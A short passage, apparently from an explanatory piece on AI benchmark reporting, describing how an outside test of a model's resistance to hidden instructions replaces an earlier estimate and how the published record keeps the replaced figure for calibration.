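The table also shows which test would be most useful next. Alder's score for resisting hidden instructions has the widest interval, so an outsider runs that test on Alder a month later and gets 81. The publisher enters 81 as a measured result with the date, and Alder's average falls from 92.0 to 88.5, which puts it last even with its remaining estimate. The earlier estimate of 95 stays in the file, marked as replaced. Its interval of 60 to 99 contained 81, but the estimate was 14 points too high, which anyone considering the same method for another model can now take into account.
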